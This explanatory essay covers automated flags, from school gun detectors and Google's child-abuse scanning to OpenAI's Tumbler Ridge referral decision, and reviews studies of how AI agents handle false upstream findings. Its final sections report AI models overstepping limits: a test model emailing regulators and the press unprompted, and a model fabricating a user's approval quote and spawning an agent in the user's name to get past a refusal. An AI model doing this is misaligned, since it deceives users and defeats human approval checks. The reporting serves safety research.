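The defence is reasonable for the detector itself. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) notes that none of the systems it discusses is 100% accurate, so a person must verify every alert. A sensitive detector can be worth having if false alerts lead only to a quick look. Carder's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (2026) reports that an AI system in another district identified six real firearms.

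But a gun-detection program also includes the people who receive its alerts and the way they learn about cancellations, and those parts failed at Kenwood. Omnilert's human monitoring, for which the county had set aside $560,000 a year, also missed an error that the county's reviewers caught within two minutes. After the students sued, Omnilert said it was "truly sorry" for the fear they had experienced.

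### Current status and uncertainty in software agents

An AI agent that reads a flag at the start of a task has a copy, like the principal's screenshot. The upstream system may retract the flag while the agent spends several minutes collecting other records. The agent should therefore use the reference number to check the flag's status again immediately before acting.

A flag can still be cancelled between the agent's check and its action. If the agent sees an active flag at 7:05:59 and acts at 7:06:01, it will miss a cancellation at 7:06:00. For an action such as freezing an account, the bank's software can prevent this by checking the status itself and refusing the instruction if the flag has changed. If the lookup fails, the agent should report the status as unknown and contact the assigned reviewer rather than assume the flag is still active.

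A retraction can also arrive after the agent has acted, so the agent needs a record of everyone it told. It can then send each of them the correction and ask them to acknowledge it. The Kenwood principal allegedly never acknowledged the cancellation. If the system had detected this and prompted someone to phone her, the caller would have had about ten minutes to reach her before she contacted the resource officer.

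When an agent passes on a flag, it should include the source, the time, the confidence score, how often similar flags have been right, and the result of any review. An accurate report at 7:17 would have read: "Camera software flagged a possible gun at 7:04. School safety staff cancelled the alert at 7:06. Nobody has reported seeing a gun." A dispatcher who received that message would have had little reason to send armed officers.

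Agents can easily lose these details when they summarise one another's messages. If the first agent shortens "possible gun, cancelled" to "gun", the next cannot recover the missing words from the summary. Each agent should pass on the original status and score unchanged, with a link to the live record, and add its own summary separately. Police who receive a referral from an online company need the same information.

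## Reporting users to the police after an automated flag

In February 2021, Google's software flagged a San Francisco father's photographs of his sick toddler as child abuse, and Google reported him. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user for violent activity, and OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. The following February, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees at both companies reviewed the flags, so neither case involved a model contacting the authorities on its own.

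### A father's photographs

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a father, identified only as Mark, who photographed his son's swollen penis to keep track of the problem. A nurse then asked for pictures ahead of a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, which worked. But Mark's phone had copied the photographs to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his emails, his contacts and the pictures of his son's first years. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number and couldn't get the security codes he needed to log in to other accounts.

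Companies search for such images in two ways. The first, *hash matching*, finds copies of known images. Once a person has confirmed that an image shows child sexual abuse, software converts it into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and stores the hash in a database. The software then computes a hash for each file that users upload and checks it against the database. Some tools also recognise slightly altered copies. A match can still mislead if the person who reviewed the original misjudged it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for these reports, therefore has analysts review an image at least three times before sharing its hash, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

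*Classification* looks for new images. A model trained on abusive and innocent pictures estimates which group a new picture belongs to. It can find children whose abuse nobody has reported, which hash matching cannot do. But the picture may not show why someone took it. Google's classifier flagged Mark's photographs. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022) says that about 90% of the images Google reports match known ones, and that trained staff review every new image before Google reports it.

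A Google reviewer would therefore have looked at Mark's photographs. The Times reporter also saw them and thought the decision to flag them was understandable, because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. Google's head of child safety said the reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. The reviewers then searched the rest of the account and found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

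The doctor had the evidence that explained the photographs, so having more reviewers look at the same account would not have provided independent verification. Google had also flagged a father in Houston for similar pictures, and he cleared his name by showing a detective his messages with the paediatrician.

The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to reach Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. When he asked the investigator to tell Google he was innocent, the investigator said there was nothing he could do. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to reopen the account.

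Google said it stood by its decision. It could drop Mark as a customer on weaker evidence than the police needed to decide that he had committed a crime. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suspected that Google found it easier to turn away customers like Mark than to work out which photographs of children are acceptable. Mark considered suing, but decided it wasn't worth the $7,000 it might cost.

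A smaller, temporary measure would have done less harm. Google could have blocked the photographs and kept a copy of the account for the police, while leaving Mark's phone number and email working. The investigator could then have contacted Mark, who could have shown him the doctor's messages.

In October 2022, two months after the Times article, Jasper promised that users would be able to submit documents from the police or other professionals when they appealed. Appeals can still be slow. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who could not get into his Google accounts for months after a flag correctly identified abuse images in a widely used training dataset he had uploaded. He had not known the images were there, and he reported the dataset to a child safety organisation.

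Jasper calls Google's false positive rate "incredibly low". That may be true of hash matches, but the rate depends on which cases Google counts as mistakes, and it presumably doesn't count Mark's. The Times found only two cases like his in a year when Google filed more than 600,000 reports, but such mistakes may not be rare, because people wrongly suspected of child abuse have good reason to keep quiet.

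### Reports that nobody has viewed

US law does not require companies to search for child abuse material. But a company that learns of an apparent violation involving such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible, and can be fined for knowingly and wilfully failing to do so. NCMEC then makes the report available to the police. The reporting duty does not require the company to close the user's account.

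Companies can also report hash matches without anyone looking at the files. *United States v. Wilson*, decided in 2021 by the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states), began in June 2015, when Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to known abuse images and reported him automatically. Nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened the files when an officer in San Diego viewed them without a warrant. He used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Police found a thumb drive containing thousands of abuse images.

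The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, the police may generally repeat that search without a warrant, provided they go no further. The government argued that Google had already searched Wilson's files by scanning them. The judges disagreed and vacated Wilson's conviction, because Google's report gave only a broad category and the officer was the first person to see what these files showed.

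The flag in Wilson was correct, but the court objected to how the police confirmed it. The court suggested that they might have obtained a warrant without opening the files if they had told a judge more about Google's screening. San Diego's task force now gets a warrant before opening files that the company has not viewed.

Among other appeals courts, the Second and Fourth Circuits agree with the Ninth, while the Fifth and Sixth allow police to open exact matches without a warrant. The Eleventh Circuit sided with the Fifth and Sixth on July 9, 2026. *CA11*, a legal blog post on that ruling, quotes the court's reasoning that the computer had only saved one person the trouble of confirming what another had already concluded.

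An inexact match is harder to treat this way. *United States v. Johnson* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit decided three weeks later, involved 19 reports that Google's video tool had sent without human review. The tool also flags altered videos and videos that mix known abuse with other material. The judges knew of no court that had let police open inexact matches without a warrant on this theory. They left the question open and upheld the conviction on other grounds.

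Google reviews every new image but only some matches, which makes sense under the cost rule because reviewers spend their time on the flags most likely to be wrong. A reviewer would probably have confirmed the match in Wilson's case.

### How many reports police can use

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. It escalated more than 53,000, or about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. It classed more than 18.8 million as referrals, which means the company gave the police enough information to act on, not that a crime was confirmed. It classed more than 4.5 million as informational, because they contained too little information or concerned images that many people had already reported. These two figures add up to more than the total, so they can't be read as shares of it.

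Many reports are of little use to investigators. More than 10% of reports from companies lacked the information needed to show where the offence took place. Amazon's AI service sent over 1.1 million reports about possible abuse images in training data, and none had usable information about an offender or victim.

Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, according to BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a release on sexual offences against children. Of these reports, 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law. The federal police passed cases to state authorities only about 16,000 times, or once for every 13 reports, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The other reports were not all mistakes, as some may have concerned the same suspect and some may have described conduct that is illegal in the United States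 but not in Germany.

In 2024 Congress extended the duty to report to cover online enticement and sex trafficking of children. An investigator in New Mexico testified that tips from Meta doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that many lacked crucial images or text, or did not describe a crime. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* reports that officers suspect Meta's AI of flagging too much to avoid penalties. But the wider duty also exposes serious crimes. NCMEC received 1.4 million enticement reports in 2025, including more than 800 in which an offender had travelled to meet a child.

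Less scanning would reduce the burden on investigators but leave more abuse undetected. In December 2020 a change in EU law stopped companies from scanning voluntarily, and NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records that reports about EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning to resume. That exemption expired on April 3, 2026. The amount of abuse is unlikely to have fallen that much, so many of the missing reports were probably cases of abuse that went undetected. The figure measures reports rather than rescues or convictions, so it doesn't show how many of the missing reports would have helped a child.

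### OpenAI's decision before Tumbler Ridge

The US duty to report does not cover planned violence, so OpenAI set its own threshold. Under its 2025 policy, quoted by Futurism, it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It did not refer users who seemed likely to harm themselves because, it said, conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private (quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*).

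The fullest official account of the Tumbler Ridge decision is a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary does not describe what the user had written.

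Other accounts suggest that employees disagreed. Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen debated whether to alert the authorities. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, says some wanted to call the police but the company's leaders decided against it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the reviewers had recognised the danger, and better detection or training would not have changed the outcome.

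Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

OpenAI's threshold combined how likely an attack was with how soon it might happen. If an attack seems possible but not imminent, there is more time to check, which is a reason to investigate rather than drop the case. The ban also cut OpenAI off from the conversations most likely to show whether the danger was growing, so it could expect to learn little by waiting.

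By the time O'Leary wrote the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed a target, means and time, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

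OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, described the apology as "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" and has called for a national threshold for AI companies. In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). The province's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

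### Arguments for a lower and a higher threshold

The case for a low threshold rests on how much harm an attack does. Suppose an attack kills eight people, each death counts as a loss of $10 million, and the police would prevent one in five of the attacks reported to them. The average loss from failing to report an attacker (*L*) is then $16 million. If a wrongful report does $20,000 of harm (*H*), the cost rule favours reporting anyone with more than about a one in 800 chance of carrying out an attack, and nearly everyone the company reported would be harmless.

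The argument for a higher threshold is that when a system has many users, even a low error rate produces many false reports. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of the attackers and 50,000 harmless users, or about one harmless user in 10,000. About one flag in 560 is correct, which is still enough to justify a report under the cost rule. But 50,000 extra reports could overwhelm the police, and if the police then prevented only one in ten of the reported attacks, the reports would do more harm than good.

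| Policy | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Value of attacks prevented | Harm from wrongful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every flag | 90 | 50,000 | $1,440 million | $1,000 million |
| Report every flag, police overwhelmed | 90 | 50,000 | $720 million | $1,000 million |
| Report after human review | 72 | 5,000 | $1,152 million | $100 million |

In the last row, reviewers remove nine in ten of the wrong flags. They also dismiss one in five of the right ones, the kind of mistake OpenAI made. Review is still the best of the three policies, and at $30 a flag it would cost only $1.5 million.

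The table leaves out the loss of privacy for everyone else. If people know that a company may pass their conversations to the police, some will stop asking about violent thoughts, including people whom a calm answer or a helpline number might have helped. With 500 million users, an average loss of just over $2 each would cancel the benefit of the reviewed reports. Some of that loss comes from software scanning the conversations, so a company that scans but never reports causes it too.

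The harm to people wrongly reported can also be much greater than $20,000. Police searched years of Mark's private life, and Kate Klonick, another law professor, pointed out that a parent in his position could have lost custody of a child. Futurism points to the risk of "swatting", in which someone makes threats while impersonating another person so that armed police raid that person's home. A chat company may know little about who is typing, so it should tell the police how sure it is of the user's identity.

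A legal duty to report violence would make it harder for companies to ignore warnings, but it could also encourage them to report everything. Park (2025) makes a similar argument about the Cooper Davis Act, a proposed US law that would require companies to report drug crimes. Park expects the Act would encourage large-scale automated searches of users' data.

A company could also disclose less at first. It might give a police liaison officer the user's name and a two-line summary, and hand over the conversations only if the officer searched police records and found earlier threats or access to weapons. Those records are independent evidence that the company can't get by rereading the chat. This would still give the police some harmless people's names, so the officer should have to delete a name if the search found nothing.

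### Evidence that would settle where the threshold should lie

OpenAI missed one attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but we can't tell from that case how many similar accounts it closed whose owners never hurt anyone. A looser reporting rule would be easy to defend if there were 50 such accounts for each attacker. With 5,000, the rule would fail the one-in-800 test, and the police would have to sort through them all.

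OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC and 28 emergency requests from governments for data in the first half of 2026. For violence, the most useful figures would be the number of users referred to the police and what the police found in each case, such as a weapon, a credible plan or nothing. The police would have to report their findings to the company, which they did not do after clearing Mark.

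Outcomes of referrals can't reveal false negatives, so somebody also needs to follow the users whom reviewers decided not to refer. An independent body could check a random sample of them against later police records without giving the company individual results. If one in 800 of these users went on to commit an attack, a sample of 2,400 would include at least one attacker about 95% of the time. If researchers followed the sample for long enough and found no attackers, that would be fairly strong evidence that the company was right not to refer such users. Tumbler Ridge suggests that a few months would be too short.

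Researchers would also need to measure how often a police visit prevents violence, and how that changes as reports increase. If doubling the reports halves the share of attacks that police prevent, the extra reports save nobody. A company could test this by lowering its threshold in a few regions first and asking the police there how long each case waits.

Even with all these figures, people could disagree about how many harmless users the police should be allowed to investigate to prevent one death. OpenAI's employees made that choice for Canada in June 2025. Parliament would make it if Canada adopted the kind of national threshold Eby wants.

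## How language-model agents respond to upstream outputs in tests

OpenAI's employees could discuss a flag and disagree about it before deciding whether to call the police. An operator that gives this decision to a language model needs to know beforehand how the model will respond to flags, including wrong ones. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly with loan applications, code and medical images rather than cases of suspected fraud or violence.

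### When models hand a decision to a person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose escalation threshold matches the upper bound of the cost rule, tested eight models on records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

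Each trial had two turns. In the first, the language model received a case and a finding from a simple statistical model, including its accuracy, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The language model then made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate to a human. The accuracy of the finding varied from case to case, so the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each language model would escalate half the time.

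| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

The values above 100% come from fitting a straight line to the results. They mean the last two models would still escalate most decisions even if the prediction were almost certain to be right. A model's size did not predict how cautious it was. The larger Qwen model escalated more than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated much less than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

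None of these defaults is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models how serious a mistake would be. But if an operator leaves out this information, the model will use its default threshold. For the bank's account freezes, the right threshold was 99.4%, and GPT-5-mini's default is 46 percentage points lower.

The researchers also withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. A bank that checked only the average would wrongly conclude that the model was well calibrated.

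Operators can also choose a cut-off for a model's scores that allows more errors than they intended. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied automated decisions in which no human is available and the software must fall back on a cautious default when it is unsure. Across six datasets on moderation, safety and the ranking of search results, simple methods of choosing the cut-off exceeded the intended error rate in about half the settings, compared with 7.8% for a statistical method that accounts for the limited size of the test sample.

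### Stating the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which makes escalating the best policy whenever the accuracy is below 75%. They also gave the models more room to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
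|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely improved Qwen3.5-9B's choices until it could also reason at length. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice in about one in eight cases, even though it was explicitly told the accuracy.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the case, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, including the film task, which the researchers had left out of its training. When they removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. At a cost ratio of four, it was right only 48–68% of the time.

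An operator could get the same result by supplying the wrong number. Suppose a wrongful freeze is 50 times as bad as a check, and the vendor of the bank's detector truthfully advertises it as 99% accurate. The trained model would multiply the 1% error rate by 50, get 0.5, and freeze the account. It should have used the detector's precision, 8.3%, which means that 91.7% of flags are wrong. Multiplying 91.7% by 50 gives about 46, which clearly favors escalating.

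Two features of the experiment make it less informative about affected people. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what a human had done, so in the loan task a model scored well by imitating lenders, whether or not the applicants would have repaid. The experiment also counted only the labour of reviewing a decision and the harm a wrong decision would do to the person who had delegated it. Nobody told the models that a mistake might harm an applicant. A model that escalates sensibly when an error would harm its user may not do so when the error would harm a stranger, and this experiment can't show whether it would.

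### False alarms and false assurances

The accuracy figures in those tests were always true, but Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models false information from an upstream system. They used pairs of C or C++ functions, with a security flaw in one version and the fix in the other. A model had to say whether each function was vulnerable, using notes from an analysis tool. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

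Some of the notes were false. A *false assurance* described a missing safety check as present and cited a line that did not contain it. A *false alarm* described a check as missing from a function that had one. The model could have found either mistake by reading the code it was given. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone could not explain the difference.

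The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances. False alarms raised the share of fixed functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, the opposite of what their content would suggest. In its answers, the model usually responded to an alarm by going to the line in question, quoting the check and calling the note a false positive. When given an assurance, it often repeated the note as fact and moved on to another part of the code. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but may have disputed as few as 28% of the false assurances.

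Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. One of the seven, kimi-k2.6, did not fit the pattern, mainly because it called almost every function vulnerable regardless of the notes.

False assurances may be harder to refute than false alarms because a model has to establish that something is absent. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could spot most false assurances when asked to look for them. But it also rejected 45% of the true concerns, compared with 2% of the true assurances, which suggests that a model that is good at dismissing false alarms may also dismiss real ones.

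### Sceptical instructions and separate checks

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to be sceptical. Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims "to verify", and detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. When they repeated this on 192 new pairs, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. They had chosen the best of four wordings using the same functions on which they measured the first improvement, so part of that improvement was probably luck. An operator who tries several prompts on a few dozen old cases and keeps the best one can easily make the same mistake.

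Telling the model in the prompt to quote the code before relying on a note produced a smaller gain, which was not statistically significant. Printing the cited line in the prompt next to the false note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the note.

Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. The model first checks each claim against the code without judging the function, then audits the function with a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which was not significant.

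In an earlier comparison, hiding the refuted claims helped about half as much as showing them. This suggests an agent should keep a retracted flag in the file and mark it as wrong, since another record may still repeat the claim.

### From code to people

Much of this seems to favour people who have been wrongly flagged, because a fraud flag is an alarm and the models examined alarms closely. But they could do so because the code contained the answer, whereas the four cash deposits in the salon owner's account do not show where the money came from, and Mark's photographs did not show that a doctor had asked for them.

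Suppose an agent can refute 80% of the bank's false flags when the file contains the innocent explanation, and never dismisses a correct flag. If every file contained the explanation, the agent would clear about 7,990 of the 9,990 false flags, and precision would rise from 8.3% to 31%. If only 30% of the files contained it, the agent would clear about 2,400, and precision would rise to only 10.6%. In that second case, adding evidence to the files would improve precision more than using a better model.

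Failing to find something also proves less in a personal record than in code. An agent can read all 100 lines of a function and confirm that it has no safety check. But a voter may have become a citizen without any sign of it in their Social Security record, because nobody had to update the record. An agent that carries over habits from checking code could treat a gap in someone's file as confirmation of the flag.

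Assurances can also hurt flagged people by making further checking seem unnecessary. An agent may read in a case file that the person received notice and did not reply, or that a reviewer has "verified" the alert, as Omnilert's spokesperson described the image from Kenwood High School. If models accept these statements as readily as they accepted assurances about code, an agent could skip the phone call that would have cleared the person. No experiment described here tests this directly, and Liu and Gao limit their conclusions to short functions that a model audits in isolation.

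Banks and agencies could test their agents on closed cases in which investigators later established the truth. They would give the agent each file as it stood on the day of the flag, and add to half of the files a false note that someone had already checked the evidence. If the agent acted against many more innocent people when the note was present, its operator would know not to let it rely on such notes.

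### Who the claim appears to come from

Psychologists call people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice *automation bias*. It can lead to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong output. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an experiment that shows errors of commission. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings by inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%. The share for very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

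Roy and colleagues ran a similar experiment on AI agents in August 2026. They gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question. Each agent first answered from the image alone, then received a false finding, either as data from an image-analysis tool it had called or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The researchers counted how often an agent gave up a correct answer.

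| Model | Gave up a correct answer after the tool's finding | Gave up a correct answer after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The more advanced models resisted the tool far better, but they were about as likely as the weakest model to defer to the supposed radiologist.

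The imaging experiment varied both the source of the finding and how it reached the agent. The tool's finding arrived as structured data after the agent had requested it, while the radiologist's arrived as ordinary text in the conversation, where a user's instructions would normally appear. The agents may have been deferring to the user, or they may trust people more than machines. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), a separate study, found that eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms when asked directly. Roy and colleagues say that they can't separate the two explanations, and propose two further conditions that could: a machine's finding sent as ordinary text, and a radiologist's finding retrieved through a tool.

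Some of the apparent resistance to the tool also had little to do with good judgment. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false finding in the other seven. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong. An agent that ignores a tool avoids its errors but also loses the benefit of its correct findings. The sample was also very small, although the researchers had planned to use 251 images.

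The result still matters for flags, because a machine's output often reaches the next agent in a person's words, as the camera alert at Kenwood did when it reached the police. An AI agent at a bank might read an analyst's note that a customer "is laundering money", when the analyst only copied the monitoring system's alert. If models give more weight to such notes, a weak flag could become more persuasive each time someone passes it on.

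Telling the models to verify the tool's findings against the image seemed to help. With this instruction, Haiku 4.5 gave up 9 of its 18 correct answers instead of 15, and Sonnet 5 gave up none. None of these improvements was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. These results and the failed replication in Liu and Gao's study are reasons not to rely on a sceptical prompt alone.

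A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation may not notice that it has deferred. After changing a correct answer, the agents almost never mentioned any conflict between the image and the new finding. Opus 5 first described a normal curve in both halves of a patient's diaphragm and no sign of overexpanded lungs. After it was given the false finding, it reported overexpanded lungs and the loss of that curve, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Someone who saw only the second answer would think the agent had found this in the image independently. Operators therefore need to keep the agent's assessment from before it saw the flag and compare it with the later one.

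### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

An operator might ask another model to confirm each flag. How much this helps depends on how often the second model confirms a flag that is wrong. If it confirms a share *t* of the correct flags and a share *f* of the false ones, then

odds after the check = odds before the check × *t*/*f*.

The bank's detector produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Suppose the second model confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. It then passes 810 correct flags and about 500 false ones, which raises precision from 8.3% to 62%. If it instead confirms 60% of the false flags, it passes 5,994 of them, and precision rises only to 12%.

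The bank can't infer *f* from the second model's ordinary error rate. Suppose this model would wrongly flag 5% of all the bank's honest customers, or 49,950 people. Those people could include 5,994 of the 9,990 whom the first model wrongly flagged, in which case the second model would be wrong about 60% of the honest customers it checks. This could happen if both models tend to flag the same kinds of customers, such as people who run cash businesses.

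Studies suggest that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

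Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. Choosing a model from another vendor therefore does not guarantee an independent judgment.

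The 60% in that study is how often two models agree when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a flag is correct, two wrong answers are always the same. The 60% in the bank example is instead how often the second model is wrong when the first is. The bank could estimate this rate, *f*, by giving the second model 200 flags that investigators have already shown to be false. If the model confirmed 120 of them, *f* would be about 60%, give or take seven points.

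Polling many models doesn't necessarily correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

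Shared errors can also exclude the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly with every employer. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way gains little by applying elsewhere, and the same could happen to a customer whose new bank screens applications with a similar model.

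A second call to the same model can be useful. In Liu and Gao's experiment, the separate check used the same model that later did the audit, and it corrected many errors because it tested one specific claim against the code.

### Models that contact the authorities on their own

Even without a flag from another system, agents can decide that someone has done wrong and report it. The best-known test appears in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the simulation, the model worked as an assistant at a drug company and had access to email. While answering a simple question, it came across documents showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the simulated user could respond, the model emailed the Food and Drug Administration and the US health department's inspector general, and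 copied in the news organisation ProPublica.

The model's instructions were to "act boldly" in service of its values and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with normal procedures. Anthropic observed similar but less extreme actions when the instructions were subtler. The company said that such reporting might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if users gave an agent incomplete or misleading information.

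Reports based on misleading records are the bigger danger for innocent people, but the simulation did not test that risk because the fraud in it was real. An agent at Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, could have taken the averaged wages in MiDAS as proof that a claimant had lied, and emailed a prosecutor an accusation that would be hard to withdraw.

Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations per model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts include many kinds of action besides reports to the authorities. Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke unusual behaviour, so the counts are not estimates of how often the models acted this way in normal use.

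Anthropic now routinely tests its models for whistleblowing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions. The audit scores "whistleblowing", defined as unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing, separately from contacting third parties without the user's approval. The scores are averages across a very wide range of scenarios, many of which give the model nothing to report. They are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model would report an innocent person.

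The same card has more direct evidence on whether human approval can restrain an agent. In the audit, the model was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass steps that required human approval, and more readily accepted claims of permission it could not verify. Anthropic also found rare cases in its internal use. In one, the software required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation in which the user approved it. In another, a second agent refused to post a review because a message from an agent was not consent. The model then started a new agent and gave it the order in the user's name, but an automatic safeguard blocked the command.

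Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the model used them to pursue the user's task rather than a goal of its own. But they show that a bank can't protect customers just by having its agent state that an analyst approved a freeze. The software that carries out the freeze needs to get the approval directly from the analyst.

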